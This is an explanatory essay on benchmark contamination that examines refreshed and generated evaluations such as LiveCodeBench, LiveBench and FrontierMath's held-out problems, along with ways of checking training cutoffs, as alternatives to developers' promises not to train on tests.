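# Refreshed and procedurally generated AI evaluations as a substitute for developers' promises not to train on tests

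## What is a no-train pledge, and why look for a substitute?

Developers, customers and regulators judge AI models largely by evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks that a person or program marks. A developer that trains a model on an evaluation's questions can raise the model's score without improving what the evaluation measures. Outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on, so evaluators have relied on developers' promises not to train on test material. Refreshed and procedurally generated evaluations are meant to make these promises unnecessary. Refreshed evaluations take questions from sources that appeared after the model finished training, and procedurally generated ones use a program to produce new questions on demand. Most of these evaluations test abilities such as mathematics and programming, but researchers also use the approach to test safety behaviour, such as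 whether a model deceives its users.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, is a well-documented case of a test that lost its value. Each task asks a model to fix a real bug from an open-source project, and automatic checks determine whether the fix works. Developers routinely quoted their scores when they launched new models. OpenAI stopped using the test in February 2026. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company examined could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. All of these models had evidently seen at least some of the tasks in training.

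Faulty marking made the exposure matter more. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, mostly ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had checks that rejected correct fixes. When a check requires a detail that the task description leaves out, a model has to guess it unless it has seen the original fix, in which case it may know the detail. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI concluded that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the test. This exposure can happen without bad faith, because the tasks come from public code repositories, which many developers use as training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that test were broken.

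An *item* is one question, task or scenario in an evaluation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set that someone could have written to measure the same thing. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school word problems used to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model's score matters mainly as evidence of how well it would solve similar problems that are not in the test. If the model has trained on the items, the score no longer supports that inference, because the model has practised only the problems in the sample.

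*Training data* is everything a developer uses to adjust a model, from the web text of the first and longest phase to the smaller collections of worked examples and practice tasks that follow. A *static evaluation* keeps the same items from one model to the next, so the items have another chance to enter the training data each time a developer trains a new model. A *no-train pledge* is a developer's promise not to use an evaluation's items, or material derived from them, in training.

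### How a test loses its value

Test items often leak by accident. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people copy a newly released benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, from which web scrapers collect it. Items can also arrive second-hand through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The paper reports that when OpenAI evaluated GPT-3 in 2020, it flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks in their review reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that the items are already in circulation.

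A developer can also train on the test items deliberately. This affects the score in the same way as a leak, and an outsider who finds that a model reproduces test questions usually cannot tell which happened.

Finally, a developer can train on close imitations of the test items instead of the items themselves, such as thousands of commissioned or generated problems with the same format, topics and difficulty. This may teach the model the underlying skill or just how to do well on that test, and only a comparison with its scores on other tests can show which.

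*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024), which presents an evaluation regularly updated with recent material, distinguishes two kinds of contamination. *Test-set contamination* means that the training data contains the evaluation's questions and answers, whether by accident or by design. *Task contamination* means that the training data closely resembles the evaluation without containing it. White and colleagues treat resemblance as a matter of degree and give the example of the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. A model trained on AMC questions needs to generalize very little to answer the same questions with the wording changed and the answer choices reordered. A model trained on the 2023 paper needs to generalize a good deal more to answer the 2024 paper. White and colleagues consider the second case "fair game", since developers commonly train on competition problems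 and test on unseen ones. They still try to discourage excessive use of look-alikes, partly by keeping their question-generating code private. They also concede that a limited fraction of LiveBench probably suffers from test-set contamination, because some of its questions date from November 2023 and had changed little or not at all.

A typical pledge clearly forbids deliberate training on the test items and, if it extends to derived material, on reworded copies. Accidental leaks are harder to classify, because a developer that scrapes the web can break its promise without knowing it, unless it also undertakes to search its data and remove any test material it finds. The pledge doesn't cover similar items that the developer produced independently, so a company can keep its promise and still report a score that overstates what its model can do.

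### Canary strings

Benchmark authors have tried to help developers avoid accidental leaks, most famously with the canary string, a unique sequence of characters placed in every file of a benchmark. Developers can easily keep these files out of their training data by searching for the string and discarding every document that contains it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks from 2022, whose authors wanted the string to appear in discussions of the benchmark as well as in the tasks.

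Canary strings did not keep BIG-bench out of the training data of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond*, attribute this partly to a lack of enforcement, since developers must know about the string and choose to act on it. Even if they do, their filter will miss any question that someone has pasted into a forum without the string. A canary string makes it easier for developers to honour a pledge they already intend to keep, but a developer that wanted the test material could search for the same string to collect it.

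### The FrontierMath arrangement

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original and very hard mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and kept nearly all of the problems unpublished, which many people took to mean that no AI company could train on them. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model, whose FrontierMath score Fortune (2025) reported as just over 25%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that mathematicians had written the problems without knowing who was paying for them.

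Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, answered in the comments. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. The no-train pledge was, in his words, "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training." Epoch AI's later formal statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, set out the terms of access but contains nothing about training. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalizing, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

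Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about how much the lack of a written promise mattered. Several urged Epoch AI to get one. One contributor to the benchmark replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept it and because people often fail to notice that they are training on test data. Another commenter thought a binding document would still help, because if a whistleblower revealed a breach, the company would face more legal risk than it would over a spoken assurance. Besiroglu argued that AI companies themselves benefit greatly from having uncontaminated tests. That argument is fair for the tests a company uses to guide its own research, but weaker for the scores it announces at a product launch.

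The wording also left a gap, because training on a problem is only one way to profit from it. A developer can run many experimental models on the problems, see which training methods score best, and keep those methods, without adding any of the problems to the training data. Critics commenting on the LessWrong post considered this the larger concern. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* disagreed, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a comparable set of problems for internal use. That is a persuasive argument that access to FrontierMath did little to speed up OpenAI's research, but the score could still be inflated, because methods chosen for their results on one set of problems will tend to look better on that set than elsewhere. An OpenAI employee said in January 2025 that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development, had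 not trained on data derived from it or aimed at it, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. This statement went well beyond the verbal agreement, but outsiders had no way to confirm it.

Epoch AI's own safeguard was the held-out set, meant for testing models on problems whose solutions no AI developer had. A model that had benefited from having the solutions should do noticeably better on the problems OpenAI could study in full than on the held-out ones. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that the team was still developing it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would own and see even the held-out problem statements, so Epoch AI could not test o3 on problems new to the company. A developer with the statements could, in principle,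 pay experts to solve them.

Later arrangements were somewhat stricter. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the main set but solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, a harder group of 48 problems, it had 28 with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 entirely. The comparisons so far give no sign of cheating:

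| Model and problem set | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, main set | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reads the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", and neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences is statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out solutions in the main set, the two rates would have to differ by roughly 15 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. In Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Those problems may be easier, which could hide a modest benefit from access to the others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* also records that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

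### Why outsiders can seldom check, and what might replace the promise

FrontierMath had an independent body with its own held-out problems and a strong reason to check for training on the test, but most evaluations have neither. The direct check would be to search the training data for test items. Roberts and colleagues point out that the full details of that data are not public for many popular models, and that simple text matching misses items with slight variations. Even a developer acting in good faith may not know whether items leaked, since Al-Lawati and colleagues consider current methods increasingly inadequate for finding them among trillions of words and word fragments. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls on developers to release their training data or to publish figures on how much of a test it contains. Such figures would be useful, but outsiders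 would have to trust them if the developer computed them on private data. Outsiders can also prompt a model to recite test items. If it recites one, it was almost certainly trained on it, but a failure to recite doesn't rule that out.

Evaluators could instead keep every item secret and let a trusted third party run the test. This prevents leaks as long as the third party is independent and careful, but the FrontierMath episode shows that whoever holds a secret test may have a sponsor. Al-Lawati and colleagues also warn that this approach makes results harder for others to verify.

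Refreshed and generated evaluations are proposed as a substitute because a model cannot have trained on an item that did not exist until its training was over. If evaluators can show that the items are newer than the model, then for those items they need no promise about web scraping, filtering or restraint, and it no longer matters whether the developer is honest or even knows what its training data contains. In principle this rules out test-set contamination, both accidental and deliberate. It does not rule out task contamination, because a new problem can still closely resemble thousands that the model has already practised.

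## How do refreshed evaluations work, and what have they revealed?

To tell whether an item in a refreshed evaluation is new to a model, an evaluator compares the date the item became public with the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which no data entered its training, according to the developer. If the model does much better on older items than on newer ones of the same kind, it may have trained on the older ones.

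### How LiveCodeBench works

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programming. It takes its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, websites that hold regular contests in writing short programs. The published version has 612 problems from contests held between May 2023 and August 2024.

A program collects each problem from the contest site, along with any tests and correct solutions the site provides. It discards problems with images and problems that cannot be marked by simply comparing outputs, such as those with several correct answers. Jain and colleagues also leave out the hardest problems, because a problem that every model fails does not help to compare models. They use only the beginners' contests on AtCoder and take very little from Codeforces, where even the easier divisions proved too hard for the models of the time. Of the 511 problems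 in the set by May 2024, 267 came from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and nine from Codeforces.

The program then tags the problem with its contest date. That date is a good guide to when the problem became public, since organizers normally keep problems secret until the contest begins.

Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should produce. AtCoder publishes its tests, but LeetCode hides its own, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write small programs that produce inputs for LeetCode problems. Some inputs are random, and others are designed to catch faulty solutions. The researchers checked these inputs against solutions known to be correct. A problem has about 18 tests on average.

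Finally, the model writes ten programs for each problem. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, and the model's score is the share of its programs that are correct. The evaluator counts only problems later than the model's cutoff, or later than its release if the developer has not published a cutoff. A fair comparison of several models has to use only problems later than the latest cutoff among them. Jain and colleagues limited their main comparison to problems from September 2023 onward to exclude those that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained its models on, which left 349 of the 511 problems. The remaining problems still included two months' worth from before the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

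### The drops on LeetCode

Several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after their training cutoffs. The score of DeepSeek's largest coding model fell sharply on problems published after August 2023, the end of its listed training period. Its base version, which DeepSeek had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o's score fell on problems published from November 2023, around its stated cutoff. Mistral's coding model, Codestral, solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed higher scores on LeetCode contests from July and August 2023 and acknowledged that those problems might have been in the training data.

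A change in the difficulty or kind of LeetCode's problems can hardly explain all of the drops, though harder problems may have contributed. Such a change should have made all the models worse at the same time, but these three got worse at different times, each near its own cutoff. GPT-4 Turbo is a useful comparison because its listed cutoff of April 2023 comes just before the first problems in the set, so all of them should have been new to it. Jain and colleagues found no significant variation in its score from month to month.

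On AtCoder problems, scores stayed fairly steady throughout. One plausible reason is that the training data contained much more LeetCode material, since many people prepare for job interviews on LeetCode and post their solutions online. The steady AtCoder scores also count against explaining the LeetCode drops by something that affects all recent problems, such as models being generally worse at new material. They don't rule out a change specific to LeetCode, but the staggered timing of the drops is better evidence against that.

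LiveCodeBench also showed that some models had become much better at an older test than at programming in general. The older test, HumanEval, is a static set of 164 short programming problems. A small DeepSeek model solved 60% of HumanEval+, a version with more thorough tests, but only 26% of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. It ranked above Command R+, a model roughly 100 times larger, on HumanEval+ but scored clearly below it on LiveCodeBench. Most of the models with such a gap were open models that developers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on smaller, specialized datasets. Jain and colleagues suspect that these models were overfitted to HumanEval. However, HumanEval's problems are also simpler and less varied, so a model with narrow skills could show the same gap without having trained on them.

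### The cutoff as a natural experiment

Researchers were comparing models' performance on older and newer problems before LiveCodeBench existed. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Horace He reported on Twitter that the model had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Roberts and colleagues followed up with a much larger study of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models of that period. They treated the GPT models' training cutoff of September 2021 as a natural experiment, because it determined which problems could have entered the training data and had nothing to do with how hard the problems were.

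Roberts and colleagues used problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. They compared scores on problems from before and after the cutoff, and counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. A model that had memorized solutions should do better on problems that appeared there often, but only if those problems were older than the cutoff.

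The results for GPT-4 fit this prediction. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count, its odds of passing a test on an older Codeforces problem were 4.5% higher, and its odds of correctly answering an older Project Euler puzzle were 47.8% higher. The newer problems showed no statistically significant relationship. None of the models solved any of the 73 Project Euler puzzles published after September 2021. Roberts and colleagues had asked for the answer to each puzzle without a program, so a model that had not memorized the answer could only work it out in its own text. The models therefore quite likely recalled their correct answers to the older puzzles.

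This study checked more directly than LiveCodeBench did whether the problems had become harder. Roberts and colleagues compared the difficulty ratings of problems from before and after the cutoff, as well as the topics of the Codeforces problems, and found no significant change in either. One of their checks gave less support to memorization, because the models were no better at recalling the titles of problems that appeared often on GitHub. They also acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could have affected both the models' exposure to a problem and their success on it. But such a factor would have to stop having an effect at the cutoff to produce the pattern they found.

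### Why a drop can mislead, and so can its absence

*AlgoBench* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, offers another way to separate exposure from difficulty by testing models on published programming problems and on altered versions of them. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024. Its scores on the altered versions were 38.2 percentage points lower for the 2020 problems and 23.1 points lower for the 2024 ones, or about 44% and 41%. If the later problems had been much harder, their altered versions should have been much harder too, so these results suggest that most of the drop on the originals came from familiarity with older problems.

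Memorization does not fully explain the gap between scores on original and altered problems, although *AlgoBench* uses that gap to measure how much of a score can come from memorization. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was in late 2023, so it should not have seen the 2024 problems in either form, yet a gap of 23 points remained. The alterations must have made the problems harder or stranger in some way unrelated to memorization.

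Scores can also drop where contamination is impossible. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions about real events, using only events whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. It then split these events into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for contamination. The paper attributes the difference to the models' knowledge of the world gradually going out of date after their cutoffs. Contest problems depend much less on current events, so the effect is probably weaker in LiveCodeBench.

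Zhang and Stadie also prove that an evaluator cannot determine from scores alone how much a model gained from exposure to outcomes. For questions older than the cutoff, the evaluator observes only the model's actual error, which equals its error without exposure minus the reduction due to exposure. An observed error of 0.15 could mean that the model had no exposure, or that exposure reduced its error from 0.25. More questions would make the 0.15 estimate more precise but would not help distinguish these cases.

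The evaluator therefore needs some outside information, and Zhang and Stadie suggest two sources. An evaluator who knows the exact cutoff can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, because a model's ability should change gradually across question dates, while memorized answers stop at the cutoff. Otherwise, the evaluator can use a second model for which all the questions are new, and subtract its change in error over the same period from the suspected model's change. GPT-4 Turbo served as an informal control of this kind in LiveCodeBench. When Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models, they found one clear sign of exposure at a cutoff, but no significant exposure at the dates they tested in five models that had done better on older questions.

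A model that shows no drop may still have seen the material. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers, then tested eight models on them. On average, the models did 2.2 percentage points better on papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers then made questions by blanking out words in the abstracts of such papers. With these questions, most models did worse on the newer papers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fell from 48.1% to 42.9%. The drops were smaller for the more recent models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, which fell by 0.7 points.

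Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems without changing the underlying solutions, and the drop after the cutoff largely disappeared. Their explanation is that a model can recall a text when a question repeats its wording but often fails to connect a rewritten question with the same text. Rewriting therefore seems to remove much of the benefit of memorization, which helps evaluators who want to limit it. However, a steady score on rewritten questions is weak evidence about what a developer trained on.

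### How large a drop can a window detect?

The LeetCode results come from two-month windows with only about 40 problems each, so a model's score can vary a good deal by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a model that solves a share *p* of *n* problems. For 40 problems and a pass rate of 50%, this is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 8 percentage points.

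A comparison between two windows is less certain still, because both scores vary. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 11 points. A drop has to be about twice this, 22 points, to be significant by the usual standard. A model with a true drop of 22 points would miss that threshold about half the time. A true drop would have to be about 31 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

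| Problems in each window | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant drop | Drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 points | 11.2 points | 22 points | 31 points |
| 120 | 4.6 points | 6.5 points | 13 points | 18 points |
| 349 | 2.7 points | 3.8 points | 7 points | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | 4 points | 6 points |

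These figures assume a 50% pass rate and treat each problem as either solved or unsolved. LiveCodeBench averages ten attempts per problem, so the true errors are somewhat smaller. DeepSeek's fall from about 60% to almost zero is far too large to be chance. Codestral's 8-point drop is much less certain. At its pass rates, a drop of that size would be significant only with about 250 problems in each period, so the result is borderline even if Jain and colleagues used all 612.

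An evaluator can combine several windows on each side of the cutoff, as in the second row of the table, but this is hard to do for a new model because few problems have been published since its cutoff. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of whether a single number can describe progress in AI, restricted LiveCodeBench results for 66 models to problems published after each model's release. Only about 15% of the results remained, from 39 models. These models were also tested on different problems, and the mix of problems changes over time. Jain and colleagues hoped to ease the shortage of later problems by adding more contest sites and an unpublished set of problems, but LiveCodeBench has since stopped receiving updates.

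The method is therefore better at avoiding contamination than at measuring it. A score based only on new problems is unaffected by direct exposure, though with as few as 40 problems it is imprecise. To show that exposure raised a model's earlier scores, an evaluator needs either a very large drop in score or several hundred problems.

### How LiveBench replaces its questions

LiveCodeBench keeps its old problems and lets the evaluator choose problems from a period that suits each model. LiveBench gives every model the same questions and gradually replaces them. It is also much broader, with about 1,000 questions in 18 tasks that cover mathematics, programming, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following.

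White and colleagues build many of the tasks from recent public material, including school mathematics competitions, *Guardian* articles, newly published datasets, film synopses and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In one task, they take the abstract of a recent scientific paper, correct any errors, and have a program insert common misspellings. The model has to restore the text without changing anything else. In another, the model has to put the shuffled sentences of a film synopsis back in order. Programs generate other tasks, such as logic puzzles about who lives where or likes what, and these need no recent source.

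A program marks every answer by comparing it with a known solution. White and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because such judges make too many mistakes on hard questions. In a small trial, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged between 10% and 46% of answers to competition problems and logic puzzles, depending on the task and on which model had written the answers. Because it relies on known solutions, LiveBench cannot include open-ended requests, such as writing a travel guide, that have no single correct answer.

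White and colleagues planned monthly updates that each replace about one sixth of the questions, so the whole set should change roughly every six months. They mainly replace the oldest and easiest tasks. They publish new questions only after a month, so about one sixth of the set is always private. After each update they rerun all the models on the leaderboard, because scores on the old and new questions are not comparable. To keep this manageable, they limit the leaderboard to about 50 models and test each one on some 200 questions a month.

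The first two updates barely changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between successive versions was above 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and average scores fell by about 1.2%. This is reassuring about the stability of the rankings but is little evidence about contamination, because most questions stayed the same between versions.

Gradual replacement also gives weaker protection than LiveCodeBench's method. A question can stay in the set for about six months, so a model with a recent training cutoff may have trained on it. Some sources, such as the mathematics competitions, produce new material only once a year. The LiveBench paper's title first called the benchmark "Contamination-Free". White and colleagues later changed this to "Contamination-Limited", which matches their admission that recent models had probably seen some of the questions.

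### Testing models on new text

Contest problems and puzzles work poorly as tests of base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) instead measures how well a model predicts newly published text. Its July 2026 data consists of 7,000 samples in 14 categories, including fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code.

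A language model reads a text piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. An evaluator can use these probabilities to compress the text by giving likely pieces shorter codes than unlikely ones. A piece with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a piece with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a piece with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The evaluator adds up the bits and divides the total by the original size of the text in bits. The result is the compression rate, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. If a model needs 600 bits for a passage of 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), its compression rate is 7.5%.

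Tan and colleagues tested 80 base models. The best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, compressed the texts to 6.0% of their original size on average. A model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) reached 9.9%. Size alone accounted for 91.5% of the variation between models. The fitted curve for the compressed percentage is 3.2 × *P*^(−0.29) + 5.33, where *P* is the number of parameters in billions. It gives about 7.1% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.5% for one with 30 billion, so the gains shrink as models grow.

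Models that compressed text better also scored higher on MMLU, a static test of more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions that has been public since 2020. For scientific papers and code, the rank correlation was a strong −0.88 (negative because a lower compression rate is better). This suggests that MMLU still ranks base models in roughly the right order, even though developers have had years in which contamination could occur. But the 80 models vary enormously in size, and large models do better on both measures. An individual developer could also have inflated its MMLU score by several points without changing the correlation much.

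Predicting text is also a different ability from solving problems. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 13B compressed news articles from July 2026 slightly better than Alibaba's much newer Qwen3.5 35B, at 8.0% against 8.3%. The newer model did much better on code. A low compression rate for news therefore shows familiarity with how journalists write, but doesn't reliably indicate whether a model can reason or program.

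Tan and colleagues did not compare texts from before and after each model's cutoff, so they could not measure how much exposure had raised scores on older texts. Despite their benchmark's name, they do not guarantee that the texts were new to every model. Publication dates and stated cutoffs may be incomplete, and a model may have trained on an earlier copy of a text. The July 2026 samples are also public, so later models may train on them.

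## What must still be taken on trust when the items are new?

New items protect a test only if the evaluator knows when the model's training ended, which model is answering, and whether that model can look up the answer. With a closed model, one that outsiders can use only through a company's servers, much of this information comes from the developer. Running the test also sends the items to the developer, which may soon be training a successor.

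### What a stated cutoff covers

Developers do not all mean the same thing by a training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the date may apply only to the first phase of training, and that records of user preferences collected later can introduce newer information. The standing instructions a company adds to every conversation can do the same.

The gap between a model's stated knowledge cutoff and the last collection of its training data can be several months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a stated cutoff of April 30. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), web crawling continued until about May, and some of the data, which the summary does not identify, was collected as late as August 6. An evaluator who relied on the April date would treat contest problems from May, June and July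 as new. At LiveCodeBench's former rate of about 38 problems a month, that is more than 100 problems the model may have trained on.

The later date is public because the EU's AI Act requires companies to complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) before they put a general-purpose model on the EU market. A false entry would carry more legal risk than a false line in a launch announcement, but the date is still the developer's own statement, and not every developer gives one. For *FinCutBench*, a test of how up to date models' financial knowledge is, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for official cutoffs for ten models. They found none for four of Alibaba's Qwen models and only partial dates for a DeepSeek model.

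Anthropic publishes separate cutoff dates for reliable knowledge and for training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025 and the training data cutoff is July 2025. The July date is the one that matters for contamination, because a model can train on a problem from a given month without acquiring reliable knowledge of that month's events. An evaluator who used the February date would wrongly count up to five months of possible training material as new.

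The safest choice is to use only items published after the model's release, since training data cannot be newer than the finished model. This excludes many items, as *CurveShift* found with LiveCodeBench, and on launch day no published item qualifies. The rule also assumes the company leaves the model unchanged after release. Outsiders can be sure of this only for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep.

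### Estimating the cutoff from a model's answers

Researchers can check a stated cutoff by asking a model about dated events and finding the date after which its answers get worse. An early method, in *Dated Data* (2024), measured how well models predicted *New York Times* articles from different months. The predictions began to get worse for articles from early 2020, when the last web crawl in the models' training collection ended. This method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text, which companies rarely reveal for closed models.

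*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates models' training cutoffs from their answers alone. It uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could reliably have answered beforehand, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates when the average grade changed abruptly. For xAI's Grok-4, the first drop came in November 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got much worse after September 2023, ten months before the cutoff the paper lists for it. Claude Sonnet 4 had one drop in February 2023 and a much larger one in December 2024, perhaps because different stages of training used data from different periods.

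GPT-3.5 Turbo also had two drops, in September 2021 and April 2022. Roberts and colleagues used September 2021 as the cutoff for their natural experiment, so a later version of one of their models may have had some knowledge from the following months. This would make a comparison around the cutoff less clear, but it would be unlikely to create a false drop, since any newer problems the model had seen would make the drop look smaller.

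Developers train models to decline questions about recent events, which makes answers to open questions hard to interpret, because a model that refuses looks much like one that does not know. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused 95% of questions about events after its second drop. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by making the model choose one of four answers. They wrote 200 questions about Chinese and American financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They then fitted a curve to each model's monthly scores that starts at a high level, declines and settles at a low level, and recorded the first month at the low level.

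The month in which a model's score reached its low level matched the stated cutoff for two Claude models and one Gemini model, but came later than the cutoff for two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol has a stated cutoff of February 16, 2026, and reached its low level in June. Harder questions do not explain the drop, because Sol's score fell by 46.8 percentage points between the first and last four months of the period tested, while four old models that could not have known any of the answers fell by an average of 3.3 points. Sol's exact month is less certain. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the questions, the middle 90% of the results ran from March to June, and March is about what the stated cutoff would predict. GPT-6 Astra reached its low level in June in 97% of the resamples. A model with no data after April 30 should have reached it in May, so Astra probably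 knew some of May's news, which fits the dates in OpenAI's summary.

Forecasting errors offer another check on what a model has already read. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's errors jumped for events after September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's for events after January 2025. Human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard, so the errors probably jumped because the models had already read about the earlier events.

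Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated facts about the American economy and had them label each answer as known or guessed. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts, where guessing would have given about 27%, but it labelled only 38% as known. Of the answers it labelled as guesses, 61% were correct. When the researchers told it to answer as if on a date before the event, the share of answers it labelled as known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. Evaluators therefore cannot use old items as new ones by telling a model to forget them.

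Estimates of a model's training cutoff also depend on the kind of fact tested. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Qian and colleagues found that accuracy on economic facts fell to chance after mid-2021, whereas Pęzik and colleagues found the last drop in accuracy on news questions in September 2023. Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023.

More importantly, all these methods measure what a model can recall about public events, which is only a rough guide to what it trained on. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall reached its low level for events from February 2025, although its training data ran until July. A developer could add solved contest problems late in training without adding news from the same months, and the model would then do well on the problems while seeming to know nothing that recent. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a stated cutoff is too early, but only an auditor with access to the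 developer's training records could confirm that nothing newer went in.

### Exposure through the company's interface

Evaluators usually test a closed model by sending the items to the company's servers through an API. The first score is unaffected because the model has already been trained, but the company now has the items and could train its next model on them. The evaluator therefore needs a promise about what the company keeps and how it uses that data, though no longer about how it trained the current model.

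Anthropic and OpenAI have similar terms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but eligible customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would monitor prompts and responses stored on the customer's own infrastructure. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an independent profile of OpenAI's model, describes a 30-day log for detecting abuse, with zero retention for approved customers. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in.

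A company's terms can differ between its products. According to its training summary, OpenAI may train on individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's models through Codex with a ChatGPT login, so their questions could have become training material, depending on the account's settings. This matters little for a test that adds new questions every month, but using the same kind of login could ruin a test whose questions must stay secret.

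Only the company or an auditor inside it can check a retention promise, because customers cannot see whether the company has deleted their data. The promise is narrower than a no-train pledge because it covers only the items the evaluator sent and affects only later models. It matters most for private items that an evaluator wants to reuse, including the newest LiveBench questions during the month before their publication, and is irrelevant to contest problems that are already public. An evaluator testing an open-weight model can avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, as Li and colleagues did with the Qwen models.

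### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A score is useful to a customer or regulator only if it describes the model that people use. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation and APIs of nine companies that serve their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering through the API was the one evaluated. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also call, and some of its reported figures came from other internal versions.

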